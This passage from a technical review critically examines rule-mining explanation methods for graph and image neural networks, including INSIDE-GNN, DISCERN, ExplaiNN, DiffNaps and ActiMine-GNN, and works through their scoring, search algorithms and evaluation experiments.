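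GNNExplainer has the opposite advantage. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both look for a subgraph that is informative about the output, which amounts to looking for a sufficient one. Counterfactual methods such as CF-GNNExplainer look for a small change that flips the prediction, so they would have been harder to beat on the removal test, but the INSIDE-GNN experiments don't include any. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that a good explanation should be both sufficient and necessary. By that standard, INSIDE-GNN and GNNExplainer are both incomplete, because each does better on only one of the two tests.

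### Uneven results by class

On BA2, the node masks have a sparsity of 0.002, so they cover 99.8% of the graph and automatically get a perfect keep score. Deleting the covered part changes the prediction for every house graph and no ring graph, because the network assigns the almost empty remainder to the ring class in both cases.

Results on other datasets also differ between classes. Ego masks flip all of the positive DD graphs but only 49% of the negative ones. On BBBP they flip 97% of the negative molecules and 14% of the positive ones. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues explain that deletion can't produce every kind of change. The house motif contains a triangle and a five-node ring doesn't, so turning a ring into a house requires adding an edge. If a network recognises houses by their triangle and calls everything else a ring, deleting parts of a ring graph can't make the network predict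 a house. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) similarly concludes from its own experiments that a network may predict a class because it finds no evidence for the alternative, and that explanations for such a default class are unreliable.

The explanation is logically sound, but it doesn't fit all the results. INSIDE-GNN's five-edge masks flip the prediction for 84% of the ring graphs on BA2, although deleting edges can't create a triangle. The network therefore doesn't need a house to output the house class. With ten edges deleted, the flip rate for ring graphs drops to 0.4%.

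Mutagen has a similar anomaly. Deleting node masks makes the network reclassify 89% of the non-mutagenic molecules as mutagenic, although Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues expect that deleting atoms will seldom make a harmless molecule toxic. The deletions also make it reclassify 80% of the mutagenic molecules as non-mutagenic. These changes show how the network responds to damaged graphs, which may differ from what the deleted part does in an intact graph.

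### Describing the nodes behind a rule

A mask shows where a rule holds in one graph, but not what the nodes that activate the rule have in common. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues warn that readers tend to treat everything inside a mask as responsible, even when the same kind of atom is equally common outside it.

One remedy is to describe the activating nodes by their position in the graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues computed four properties for every node:

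- its degree, which is the number of its connections;
- the number of triangles it belongs to;
- its clustering coefficient, which is the share of its pairs of neighbours that are connected to each other;
- its betweenness, which measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other nodes.

They added sums and averages over each node's neighbours as features, then searched for the conditions that best separate the nodes that activate a rule from those that don't, as measured by weighted relative accuracy.

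The most discriminative house rule on BA2 has six units. Its best description is a node that has two neighbours and is not in a triangle, but has a neighbour that is. In a house, this fits the two floor corners. Each is connected to the other floor corner and to a wall corner, which is part of the triangle that forms the roof.

The matching description for the ring class is a node with no triangles nearby whose degree and neighbours' degrees add up to 7. In a ring, this fits the two nodes beside the one that joins the ring to the rest of the graph, since 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. A floor corner usually has the same total, with one neighbour of degree 2 and one of degree 3, so the two descriptions differ mainly in whether there is a triangle one step away. This may be how the network tells the motifs apart.

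The house description scores 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. A score that high requires 40% to 60% of the compared nodes to activate the rule. BA2's 500 houses have 1,000 floor corners, which make up 4% of its 25,000 nodes. On the full set, a perfect description of those corners would score 0.038, so Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues must have compared the activating nodes with a similar number of others, a step they don't describe.

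Precision can be much lower across all nodes than on a balanced sample. A description that holds at 98% of activating nodes and 2% of the others scores 0.24 on a balanced sample. Across all 25,000 nodes, it would match 980 activating nodes and 480 others, so about a third of its matches would be wrong.

Some descriptions are also too general to explain a class. One house rule's best description is a node with two neighbours and no triangles nearby, which fits much of any BA2 graph. Another is a node of degree 2.

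### Discriminative subgraphs

Molecules have labelled atoms, so a fragment can describe a rule better than a node's degree can. For each rule, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues took the neighbourhood of every activating node, with a radius equal to the rule's layer, and looked for the subgraph that best distinguishes these neighbourhoods from graphs where the rule doesn't hold. They extended gSpan, an algorithm that finds the frequent subgraphs in a collection by growing them edge by edge. Like INSIDE-GNN's own search, the extended algorithm uses an upper bound on the score to discard branches. Adding an edge can't increase the number of matches, so the bound is the score the subgraph would have if every current match survived and all of them came from activating nodes.

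On Mutagen, several of the resulting subgraphs are part of known toxicophores, fragments that chemists associate with toxicity. A nitrogen with two hydrogens is part of an aromatic amine, and a nitrogen with two oxygens is part of an aromatic nitro group. A group of six carbons is a fragment of a bay region or K-region, two features of molecules with several fused rings.

The match with chemistry is encouraging but loose. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues show two rules strongly associated with mutagenicity, and the best subgraphs for these rules score 0.12 and 0.14. If there are as many activating nodes as non-activating ones, a score of 0.12 means that the subgraph is 48 percentage points more common around activating nodes. The subgraph therefore misses many activating nodes, appears around many non-activating ones, or both.

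Several rules also share the same subgraph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest this may be because the network contains redundant units, the rules centre on different atoms of the same fragment, or subgraphs are too crude to express how the rules differ.

### DISCERN: building a graph to fit the rule

*What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, a 2022 conference paper by Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, introduces DISCERN. This method builds small graphs, runs each through the network, and looks for one whose central node has a vector close to the rule. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, where each move adds an edge.

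Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues develop the method in a longer article, using three measures of fit. Each measure first caps the vector's components at 1 so that a few very large values can't dominate.

- Cosine similarity compares the direction of the node's vector with that of the rule, written as 1 for its units and 0 for the rest.
- Cross-entropy adds up the logarithms of the node's values for the rule's units.
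- Relative cross-entropy subtracts the best cross-entropy that the node achieves for any other rule.

DISCERN averages the chosen measure with a realism score, which is higher when the graph's bonds and numbers of connections are common in the data.

The measures give high scores to different graphs. For a rule with ten units, a node where nine of them have the value 1 and all other units are off has a cosine of 0.95, even though it doesn't activate the rule. A node where all ten have the value 1, along with five other units, activates the rule but has a lower cosine, 0.82. Cross-entropy ranks the two nodes correctly, because the missing unit contributes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, but the five extra units don't affect it.

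With 5,000 rounds, DISCERN takes 20 to 50 seconds per rule, so 60 rules take less than an hour. On all six datasets, its graphs come closer to the rules than those of the alternatives. On Mutagen, the average distance between the node's vector and the rule is 3.47 for DISCERN with cosine, 3.90 for the discriminative subgraphs, 4.46 for the best version of another graph generator and 4.63 for random graphs.

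But distance is a poor test of whether a graph activates a rule. A node with no active units is a distance of √n from a rule with n units. For a rule with nine units, that distance is 3.0, which is smaller than DISCERN's average distance on any dataset.

The two mutagenicity rules show how much the choice of measure matters. For one rule, cross-entropy produces part of an amine group, relative cross-entropy produces ammonia, and cosine produces a vinylidene group, which contains no nitrogen. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that all three are known to be toxic, but a chemist would draw different conclusions from each. For the other rule, the cross-entropy graph contains a hydrogen atom with two bonds, which is chemically impossible.

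DISCERN's graphs can also serve as masks when they occur in the molecule being explained. With cosine, using these graphs instead of node masks lowers the removal score from 0.582 to 0.319 on Mutagen and from 0.490 to 0.124 on DD, so INSIDE-GNN loses much of its advantage on the removal test. On Aids, the keep score improves, falling from 0.767 to 0.119, but the masks are about three times as large. On BA2, however, the removal score rises from 0.342 to 0.471, and the masks shrink from nearly the whole graph to 36% of it.

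### Trimming a typical example

Kamal and colleagues start from a real graph instead of building one from nothing. Among the graphs that activate a rule, they find the median, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. The distance compares both the atoms and how they are connected. Computing it for every pair is slow, so they compare only a varied sample. For one Mutagen rule, they used 1,239 of 3,490 graphs, which cut the time by almost 60%.

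The median is realistic because it comes from the data, but it may include parts unrelated to the rule. Kamal and colleagues therefore try deleting each node in turn, keep the deletion that raises the cosine most, and repeat until no deletion raises it further. For one Aids rule, this raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms.

They state that the median is certain to activate the rule, but this is no longer guaranteed after trimming. As with DISCERN, the cosine can rise even when one of the rule's units switches off.

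### Comparison with XGNN

*XGNN* (2020) explains a whole class without examining hidden units. It trains a generator to produce graphs that maximise the network's predicted probability for that class. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used it to generate 20 graphs for each Mutagen class, with at most six atoms each. Only one of the 40 graphs occurred in any molecule in the dataset. It was a carbon bonded to two carbons and a hydrogen, a common fragment that appears in 21,100 neighbourhoods. For the other 39, the largest part shared with a real molecule made up 60% of the generated graph on average.

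Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues conclude that XGNN's graphs are unrealistic, which is a serious drawback for a chemist who wants to learn about molecules. But INSIDE-GNN takes its subgraphs from the dataset, so they are bound to be realistic.

XGNN also has a different aim. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), which describes another graph generator, argues that nobody knows the true features a network has learned for a class, so the direct measure of an explanation for that class is the score the network gives it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues don't report that score for INSIDE-GNN's subgraphs. An impossible molecule that the network classifies as mutagenic with high confidence can still reveal something about the network, though not about chemistry.

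They also object that XGNN reduces each class to a single prototype, when different phenomena can lead to the same class. But their own comparison used 20 graphs per class, and *GNNInterpreter* recommends generating several. The stronger argument for rules is that each description belongs to a particular group of units in a known layer, whereas a generated graph reflects only the final output.

### When a description doesn't trigger its rule

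*What Does My GNN Really Capture?* aims to find a subgraph whose presence in a graph triggers the rule. A subgraph that fits the rule well on its own may not trigger it inside a larger graph, because a node's vector also depends on what surrounds the subgraph. Suppose a unit at a carbon atom receives +1 from a neighbouring nitrogen and −2 from a neighbouring oxygen. The carbon-nitrogen subgraph activates the unit on its own, but not in a molecule where the carbon is also bonded to an oxygen.

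Cutting a fragment out can change its activations too. These networks divide each neighbour's contribution by the square root of its number of connections, including one to itself. An atom with four neighbours therefore has five connections. If the cut leaves it with one neighbour, it has two connections and its contribution grows by 58%, which can switch units on or off.

This may affect even the untrimmed medians. For some Aids rules, Kamal and colleagues compare more than 10,000 graphs, but the dataset has only 2,000 molecules, so these graphs are probably neighbourhoods cut out around activating nodes. A neighbourhood that activated the rule inside its molecule may not activate it on its own.

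Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge the problem for node descriptions and discriminative subgraphs, which they fit to the rule's support without using the network again. They recommend using the network in this step. DISCERN does so for isolated graphs, but none of these experiments measures how often a molecule containing the fragment activates the rule. A direct test of the claim would be to attach each fragment to molecules that lack it and count how often the rule then holds.

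## ExplaiNN: compressing the activations of image networks

Fischer and colleagues designed ExplaiNN for image classifiers. It mines rules from layers with thousands of hidden units, too many for an exhaustive search like INSIDE-GNN's. Each rule links units in two layers, and ExplaiNN scores the rules as a set by how much they compress the activation matrix.

In a rule X → Y, the head X is a set of units from one layer and the tail Y is a set of units from the other. The search starts at the output and works backwards, so the first heads consist of classes. For example, a rule might be "if the class is Siberian husky, units 5, 19 and 40 are usually active", whereas an INSIDE-GNN rule runs from hidden units to a class. Each image is one row of the matrix, which has columns for both layers, so support in this section is a number of images.

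### The shortest message

Suppose someone has to send the activation matrix to a receiver who must reconstruct every cell. Sending each unit's column separately wastes bits if some units switch on together. The sender can instead state these regularities as rules, then send only the information the receiver still needs to reconstruct the matrix. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best rule set is the one that makes the whole message, rules plus data, as short as possible. A rule is therefore worth including only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. The method needs only the message's length, so no message is actually sent.

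The baseline message treats every unit separately. A unit that is active on t of n images costs

log2 C(n, t) + Lpc(n)

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t images out of n. The first term identifies the images, and the second covers the cost of sending t itself, which is 3.72 bits when n is 100.

The paper's supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, gives an example using a table with 100 rows and four units, A to D. The rule A → BC applies to the 40 rows where A is active and holds on 30 of them.

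| Part of the message | Baseline (bits) | With A → BC (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A, active on 40 rows | 93.47 | 93.47 |
| B, active on 35 rows | 89.82 | 26.17, for the 5 rows left over |
| C, active on 33 rows | 87.93 | 17.30, for the 3 rows left over |
| D, active on 35 rows | 89.82 | 89.82 |
| The 30 rows where the rule holds | – | 29.66 |
| Row counts for the four units | 14.88 | 14.88 |
| The rule itself | – | 13.14 |
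| Total | 375.92 | 284.44 |

The receiver already knows where A is active, so picking 30 of those 40 rows takes only 29.66 bits, and this choice determines most of the values of both B and C. Stating the rule takes 4.04 bits for the sizes of its head and tail, 5.99 bits to name the three units and 3.11 bits for the number of rows where it holds. The net saving is 91 bits.

Two separate rules, A → B and A → C, would make the message about 37 bits longer if the leftover rows of B and C all lie outside A's 40, because the sender would have to state two rules and pick out the same 30 rows twice. The joint rule therefore scores better when B and C are active on the same rows. INSIDE-GNN avoids repetition by updating its background model after each rule, whereas in ExplaiNN a redundant rule fails to shorten the message.

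The score also tends to reject rules that could arise by chance. If D were active on 14 of A's 40 rows, the number expected by chance, adding A → D would lengthen the message by 25 bits. The rule starts to shorten the message only when D is active on about 25 of the 40. This threshold is high partly because the code is inefficient. The receiver could infer that the remaining rows of D lie outside A's 40, but the code still picks them from all 100.

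But compression in this direction doesn't make a rule discriminative. Suppose a unit is active on 400,000 of a million images, including 950 of the 1,000 pictures of huskies. In a layer of 4,096 similar units, the rule "husky → this unit" saves more than 200 bits, because 95% is far above the unit's usual rate of 40%. Yet only 0.24% of the images that activate the unit show huskies. The rule describes how the network typically responds to pictures of huskies, but seeing the unit activate reveals very little about an image's class.

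### From "all of" to "any of"

Strict conjunctions cause two problems. No image belongs to two classes, so a rule with the head "husky and malamute" would never apply, although the two breeds may well share units. Hidden activations are also noisy, and a single inactive unit makes a conjunction false.

Fischer and colleagues therefore give each rule two thresholds. The rule applies if at least l of the head's units are active, and it holds if at least k of the tail's units are. Setting a threshold to 1 means "any of", and setting it to the number of units means "all of". For a head made of classes, l is 1.

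The next table shows the effect on an invented tail of five units. Each unit is active on 90% of the images of one class and on 20% of other images, independently of the other four units.

| Units required | Holds on images of the class | Holds on other images |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 59% | 0.03% |
| At least 4 | 92% | 0.7% |
| At least 3 | 99% | 6% |
| At least 2 | 99.95% | 26% |
| Any | 99.999% | 67% |

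Requiring four units instead of five recovers most of the missed images and admits few others. ExplaiNN chooses the threshold automatically by trying each one and keeping the one that gives the shortest message. A relaxed rule describes the data only approximately, so the message must also include corrections, which list the inactive tail units where the rule holds and the active tail units where it applies but doesn't hold. A threshold that is too loose requires many corrections, which make the message longer.

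The relaxed rules are harder to read than conjunctions. "At least three of these five units" covers ten triples, and you can't tell from the rule which of them occur or whether one unit is nearly always among them. Relaxed rules also lack the property that lets itemset miners prune. Adding a unit to an "any of" condition never lowers its support, so when the threshold can vary, low support is no longer a reason to abandon a branch.

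### Searching for a set of rules

With |Ii| units in the head layer and |Ij| in the tail layer, there are 2^(|Ii| + |Ij|) strict rules, counting those with an empty side. Any subset of these rules is a possible answer, so the number of rule sets is 2 to the power of the number of rules. Two layers of three units each give 64 strict rules and 1.8 × 10^19 rule sets. If the thresholds can vary, there are 144 relaxed rules and 2.2 × 10^43 rule sets.

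The score does little to narrow the search. *Sets of Robust Rules, and How to Find Them* (Fischer and Vreeken), which introduces GRAB, a predecessor of ExplaiNN, uses counterexamples to rule out two properties that would make a greedy search safer. One is monotonicity, which would mean that adding rules never lengthens the message. If A → B and A → C are already in the set, adding A → BC lengthens the message because it encodes the same cells again.

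The second is submodularity, or diminishing returns, which would mean that a rule saves less as the set of rules grows. The counterexample has a unit B that is active on 700 of 1,000 rows. A1 accounts for 500 of these, and A2 and A3 for 100 each, without overlap. After A1 → B, the remaining 200 rows of B take 717 bits to encode. Adding A2 → B reduces this to 464, which saves 253 bits before counting the bits needed to encode the rule. A3 → B then removes the remaining 464. The last rule saves more than the one before it, so a greedy search can undervalue a rule whose benefit depends on another rule not yet in the set. Guarantees such as the 63% bound for De Bie's tiles depend on diminishing returns.

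ExplaiNN uses a heuristic with two stages. In the first, it finds at most one rule for each unit in the tail layer:

1. It ranks the head units by the confidence with which each one alone predicts the tail unit, and drops those at or below a threshold θ.
2. It tries the top unit as the head, then the top two, the top three and so on, with every possible l.
3. It keeps the head that shortens the message most, if any does.

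The second stage merges pairs of rules whose heads differ by at most µ units. With µ = 1, a rule for {husky, malamute} can merge with one for {husky, malamute, Samoyed}. The merged rule takes all the tail units of both, and its head is either the union or the intersection of the two heads. ExplaiNN repeats this until no merge shortens the message.

Setting θ to zero and µ to its maximum gives the widest search and, according to Fischer and colleagues, the best compression. Stricter values save time and exclude rules a user may not care about. A µ above zero also allows merges to correct premature choices of heads in the first stage.

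Trying only the top-ranked head units is sensible when they are classes of similar size, because the classes with the highest confidence account for the most activations. It is riskier between two hidden layers, where two units may predict a tail unit well only as a pair. Other units will then rank above them, and the search may never try the pair by itself.

In the worst case, the first stage takes time proportional to n × |Ij| × |Ii|³ and the second, merging, takes time proportional to n × |Ij|⁴ × |Ii|. Merging takes most of the time when the tail layer is wide, because it can run for up to |Ij| rounds, each with about |Ij|² pairs of rules, and every merged tail has up to |Ij| thresholds to test. Fischer's doctoral thesis, *more than the sum of its parts* (2022), which has a chapter on ExplaiNN, gives smaller worst-case times of n × |Ij| × |Ii| log |Ii| for the first stage and n × |Ij|⁴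 for the second, but doubling the width of the tail layer still multiplies the time for the second stage by 16.

These limits are a poor guide to actual running times. For 1,000 classes and 4,096 units, the original merging limit is 2.8 × 10^17 steps per image, which would take nine years at a billion steps per second. On ordinary hardware, ExplaiNN took up to six hours for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and minutes for the two smaller image collections. It returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules. INSIDE-GNN took 59 hours for the DD proteins with 20 units per layer, but its search had to prove that no better rule existed, which ExplaiNN's did not.

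### Recovering planted rules

Fischer and colleagues tested whether the heuristic finds real structure by hiding known rules in artificial tables of 10,000 rows. They planted 10 to 500 rules, each with up to five units in the head and five in the tail. Each rule's frequency was between 2% and 8%, and its confidence was between 50% and 100%. They also flipped 0.1% of all cells and added five unrelated columns. When the head units were mutually exclusive, as classes are, ExplaiNN recovered the exact rules with high precision and recall and returned no redundant ones.

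In a second test, they planted 100 rules whose head units occur together and flipped between 0.1% and 10% of the cells. The tables contain few 1s, so flipping 10% of the cells adds more false 1s than there are true ones. They report that ExplaiNN remains robust with almost as much noise as signal.

The tests don't compare ExplaiNN with a competing method. Fischer and Vreeken compared GRAB, which uses conjunctive heads and a similar score, with three other miners. On random tables with no structure, GRAB returned no rules, while Kingfisher, which uses statistical tests, and Hyper+, which looks for noisy patterns, quickly returned up to millions of rules. On a table of mushroom characteristics, GRAB found 65 rules and Kingfisher about 81,000. This is good evidence that the compression score prevents a pattern explosion. However, the planted rules in both papers have the form that the method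 is designed to find, and activations in a trained network need not follow that form.

### Huskies, malamutes and totem poles

Most of the experiments on real images use VGG-S, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. To see what a group of units responds to, Fischer and colleagues generate a prototype, an artificial image that activates all the units strongly. Prototypes already existed, but someone had to choose the units, which now come from the rules.

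One rule connects seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five units in FC7, the last hidden layer. The prototype for all five units resembles the flat faces of these breeds, while prototypes for single units show little that is recognisable. Siberian huskies and malamutes, which look much alike, share one group of units, and each breed also has a group of its own. The prototype for the shared group shows their common fur pattern and the shape of their heads and ears. The huskies' group adds sharper heads and pointier ears, and the malamutes' group adds fluffier fur.

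Rules can also split a class into subgroups. The prototype for the whole Great Dane class is an unreadable blend, but ExplaiNN finds three rules for the class, each corresponding to a different coat colour and pattern.

Reading a prototype is a matter of judgement, and the experiments include no test in which people match prototypes to classes without knowing the answer. For example, one rule in the supplement connects jackfruit with squirrel monkeys, and *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* points out that the top of the monkey's head resembles the fruit in size, colour and texture. The network may have learned that resemblance, or the units may respond to two unrelated things, and the rule would look the same in both cases. The first stage gives each tail unit only one rule, and merging pools the tails, so a unit with two separate roles can't have a rule for each.

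To follow a class through several layers, ExplaiNN uses the tails of one set of rules as the heads of the next. It works backwards from the classes to FC7, FC6 and then CONV5, the last convolutional layer, whose units respond to particular parts of the image. For totem poles, the prototypes in FC7 and FC6 resemble carved animals, and the CONV5 units respond to vertical structures in the centre and roof-like shapes at the top. A chain of rules for nine dog breeds shows animals from the side, with paws at the bottom of the image. Fischer and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, since side views are common in the training photographs.

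Even if every rule in a chain has high confidence, the last rule may not apply to the class the chain started from. Suppose a group Y in FC7 is active on 100 images, ten of which show totem poles, and a group Z in FC6 is active on the other 90. If no other images show totem poles, "totem pole → Y" has a confidence of 100% and "Y → Z" has 90%, but Z is never active on a totem pole. Counting how often the last group in each chain is active on images of the original class would show whether the chain holds for that class.

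The same method can be used to examine individual filters, which are sets of units that detect the same feature at different places in an image. In a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one filter's rules mark the top stroke shared by 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, which suggests that the filter detects horizontal edges. Neither the filter's prototype nor its average activation for each digit shows this.

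Rules can also help compare two networks. A version of VGG-S trained further on 102 kinds of flowers has groups of units whose prototypes resemble particular flowers. The same units in the original network have almost the same prototypes, with less intense colours. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the extra training mostly rerouted existing information to new classes instead of creating new features.

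### Cutting the weights behind a class

Fischer and colleagues tested whether VGG-S needs the units in the rules by changing the network's weights. For each ImageNet class, they collected every FC7 unit in the tail of a rule whose head includes that class. They set the weights from those units to the class's output to zero and measured how often the network still recognised the class. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen weights leading to the same class.

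For every class, accuracy fell much further with the rule-based cuts than with the random ones, and in most cases it fell to zero. The network then often predicted a related class, such as spotted salamander for fire salamander, dumbbell for barbell or monastery for palace.

Cutting weights gives more direct evidence than counting co-occurrences, because it shows the effect of changing the network. However, the random cuts are a weak comparison. A weight affects the class's score only when its unit is active, and ExplaiNN chooses units that are usually active on the class's images. Suppose a class has 20 such units, each adding 0.5 to its score. Cutting them lowers the score by 10. Among 20 random units, perhaps two are active on a given image, and some of their weights may be negative, so cutting them hardly changes the score. A fairer comparison would cut the same number of other units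 with similar activity on the class and similar weights. Without it, the experiment shows that the class depends on these units but not that the rules group them correctly.

The published chart summarises the random cuts by the 90% quantile of their accuracies. If "quantile" has its usual meaning, nine in ten random cuts leave accuracy at or below that value, so it represents the least harmful cuts. Showing the most harmful ones would have been a stricter test.

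Fischer and colleagues interpret the replacement classes as a sign of which classes the network treats as similar. The experiment's design makes such replacements likely. If a unit supports both barbell and dumbbell, the intervention removes its contribution to the barbell score but leaves its contribution to the dumbbell score. The network then predicts the related class, although its processing of the image up to FC7 is unchanged.

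Accuracy can also drop to zero after a modest change, because the correct class only has to score below one of the 999 others. The experiment tests the effect of removing weights. A complementary test would keep only the weights from the rule's units, to check whether those units are enough for the network to recognise the class.

### No best set and no stated prior

ExplaiNN provides no upper bound on how far its rule set is from the best one. Merging in a different order might produce a shorter message. Rule sets for the same table can be compared by message length, so a user could run the search with several values of θ and µ and keep the rule set with the shortest message.

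The method also gives users no way to state what they already know. Its baseline contains only how often each unit is active. INSIDE-GNN's background model adds the number of active units in each row, which matters if some images activate far more units than others. Units then tend to be active together simply because many units are active in the same rows, and some of ExplaiNN's rules may describe only this effect. De Bie's framework would also let a user add other expectations. MDL's assumptions are built into the code lengths, for instance in the extra bits for longer rules.

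ExplaiNN handles two sets of units at a time, with up to several thousand units. Fischer and colleagues left whole networks and the attention-based networks common in language processing to future work.

### Later work from the same group

The group's later methods move away from searching through combinations. In *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search*, Walter, Fischer and Vreeken (2023) find conjunctions for each class by training a second neural network, DiffNaps, on a table of 0s and 1s. Each of its hidden units represents one conjunction, with a weight of 1 for every column in the conjunction and 0 for the rest. During training the weights can take any value between 0 and 1, and DiffNaps uses each value as the probability of drawing a 1 for the next pass. This lets ordinary gradient-based training adjust the weights even though the final conjunctions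 are discrete.

DiffNaps must reconstruct each row from the patterns present in it and predict the row's class from the same patterns. Penalties push the weights towards 0 or 1 and favour short patterns. Walter and colleagues call a pattern class-specific if it is more common in its class than in any other, and if that class is also the most likely one among the rows that contain the pattern. The husky unit would fail the second condition if any other class activated it more often in total.

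On artificial tables with 10,000 rows and 100 to 100,000 columns, DiffNaps recovered planted patterns well, though its performance declined slowly at the largest sizes. PREMISE, an earlier combinatorial method from the group, didn't finish within 24 hours on tables with more than 20,000 columns. DiffNaps's results hardly changed when random errors erased up to 20% of the planted 1s. It also found 732 patterns in a genetic dataset with 225,000 columns.

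These sizes far exceed a layer of 4,096 units, but all the real datasets are medical or biological, so it remains open how well DiffNaps works on activations. It also isn't guaranteed to find the best patterns. On tables with up to about 100 columns, it does no better than other methods, and Walter and colleagues recommend using methods with guarantees there. By that advice, exact search is still the better choice for INSIDE-GNN's 20-unit layers.

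One unit in a network may respond to several unrelated things, and rules mined from its activations inherit this problem. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by collecting, for each unit, the parts of images that activate it most strongly. It multiplies the activations in the previous layer by the unit's incoming weights to see where each activation came from, then groups image parts whose activations have similar sources. If pictures of dogs and violins activate the unit through different earlier units, they form two groups.

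DUNE then splits the unit into one subunit per group and divides the incoming weights among them. Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 3 from a fur unit, 2 from a string unit and 1 from a unit that both groups use equally. The dog subunit gets weights of 3, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit gets 0, 2 and 0.5. If the earlier units output 1, 0 and 2, the original unit's weighted sum is 5, and the subunits' sums are 4 and 1. The subunits' sums always add up to the original, so the network's predictions don't change. Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits respond to more coherent sets of images than the original units do, and that DUNE matches or exceeds other methods on this measure for several image models.

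Subunits of this kind could replace whole units as columns of an activation matrix. If the units behind the jackfruit and squirrel monkey rule have two roles, splitting them would allow a separate rule for each role. If the same earlier units activate them for both classes, DUNE should not split them, which would support the explanation that the network learned a real resemblance between the classes.

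## ActiMine-GNN: frequent sets first, output classes second

INSIDE-GNN searches for conjunctions that are both surprising and tied to one output class, and it repeats the whole search for every rule. ActiMine-GNN, which Raj and Mileo presented at a workshop in October 2025, first lists the sets of hidden units that are often active together, ignoring the classes, and then checks which sets go with which class. Listing frequent sets is a standard task with fast algorithms, so this should avoid most of INSIDE-GNN's computation.

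### From frequent sets to a decision tree

Raj and Mileo use networks with three layers of 20 units and mine each layer separately. For each layer, the method takes four steps:

1. It lists the sets of units that are active together on at least a minimum share of all nodes. Raj and Mileo try shares from 1% to 10% and choose the largest that still leaves 100 sets.
2. It discards every set that isn't closed.
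3. It ranks the rest by confidence, which it counts on graphs: of the graphs where at least one node activates the set, the share that belong to the class. It keeps at most 100 sets, all with a lift above 1.
4. It calculates what share of each graph's nodes activate each set, and fits a decision tree to these shares, with at most four tests on any path.

Each path through the tree is a rule. One rule for the ring class of the BA-2Motifs dataset (called BA2 in the INSIDE-GNN papers) requires at least one node that activates set 13 and at least one that activates set 27. These can be different nodes. A tree of depth four has at most 16 paths, so the list of rules is short no matter how many sets the miner found.

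Closure can't hide a rule here, as it can in INSIDE-GNN's published algorithm, because ActiMine-GNN counts support on nodes.

The paper is less clear about whether the rules predict the dataset's labels or the network's outputs. In the formulas for confidence and for the tree, the class is the graph's label in the dataset, and Raj and Mileo use a different symbol for the network's prediction. If the formulas are meant literally, the tree learns the labels. On BBBP, the network misclassifies 15% of the training molecules, and for those molecules the tree would learn a class that the network doesn't predict.

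### How FP-growth lists the sets

For the first step, Raj and Mileo use FP-growth, an algorithm from Han, Pei and Yin's *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation* (2000). The table below adapts an example from that paper, with hidden units in place of products. The minimum support is three rows, so the table leaves out the 11 products that appear in fewer than three.

| Row | Active units |
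|---|---|
| 1 | h1, h2, h3, h5, h6 |
| 2 | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5 |
| 3 | h1, h4 |
| 4 | h2, h4, h6 |
| 5 | h1, h2, h3, h5, h6 |

FP-growth reads the table once to count each unit. Here h1 and h2 are active on four rows and the others on three. It then reads the table again and inserts each row into a tree as a path, with the most frequent units first. Rows that start with the same units share the start of the path, and each entry records how many rows pass through it:

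- h1 (4 rows)
  - h2 (3)
    - h3 (3)
      - h5 (2)
        - h6 (2)
      - h4 (1)
        - h5 (1)
  - h4 (1)
- h2 (1)
  - h4 (1)
    - h6 (1)

The table's 20 active cells have become 11 entries, and the algorithm never needs the table again.

To find the frequent sets that contain h6, FP-growth follows the two paths that end in h6. One passes through h1, h2, h3 and h5 and represents two rows, and the other passes through h2 and h4 and represents one. h2 occurs in all three rows, while h1, h3, h4 and h5 each occur in at most two, so the conditional tree for h6 contains only h2. The frequent sets are h6 alone and the pair h2 and h6.

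For h5, the paths are h1, h2, h3 (two rows) and h1, h2, h3, h4 (one row). The unit h4 is too rare to keep, so the conditional tree has a single path, h1, h2, h3, with a count of three for each unit. Any combination of units on a single path is frequent, so FP-growth can list all eight sets that contain h5 without further counting. It can ignore h6 because it has already found every frequent set that contains h6. Treating the other four units in the same way gives 18 frequent sets in total, of which five are closed: {h1}, {h2}, {h4}, {h2, h6} and {h1, h2, h3, h5}.

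The older algorithm, Apriori, works level by level. It would combine the six frequent units into 15 candidate pairs, count them, build four candidate triples from the seven frequent pairs, and then test one set of four. In total, it would test 20 candidates, eight of them infrequent, and make three passes over the table after the first.

The difference is small here but grows quickly. Han and colleagues point out that with 10,000 frequent columns, Apriori has to test more than ten million pairs. In their experiments on large tables, FP-growth was about ten times faster, and the gap widened as the minimum support fell. Compression helps most when rows are alike. For a table of 67,557 Connect-4 positions, the tree had 165 times fewer entries than the table had frequent items. A layer of 20 units has only 190 pairs, so ActiMine-GNN probably gains more from the compression than from avoiding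 candidates.

### What minimum support does to the cost

FP-growth still has to output every frequent set. If 100 units are active together often enough, their tree is a single path of 100 entries, but it represents about 10^30 frequent sets. If all those sets hold on the same rows, only one of them is closed, so mining closed sets avoids this problem. Pei, Han and Mao adapted the same tree to mine closed sets directly. Otherwise, the amount of computation depends mainly on the minimum support.

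In *Discriminative Frequent Pattern Analysis for Effective Classification*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2007) measured this on a table of 3,196 chess positions with 73 columns. They mined closed sets, selected the useful ones and trained a decision tree on them. The times cover mining and selection.

| Minimum support (rows) | Closed sets | Time (s) | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 136 | 0.06 | 97.1% |
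| 2,800 | 1,031 | 0.47 | 97.4% |
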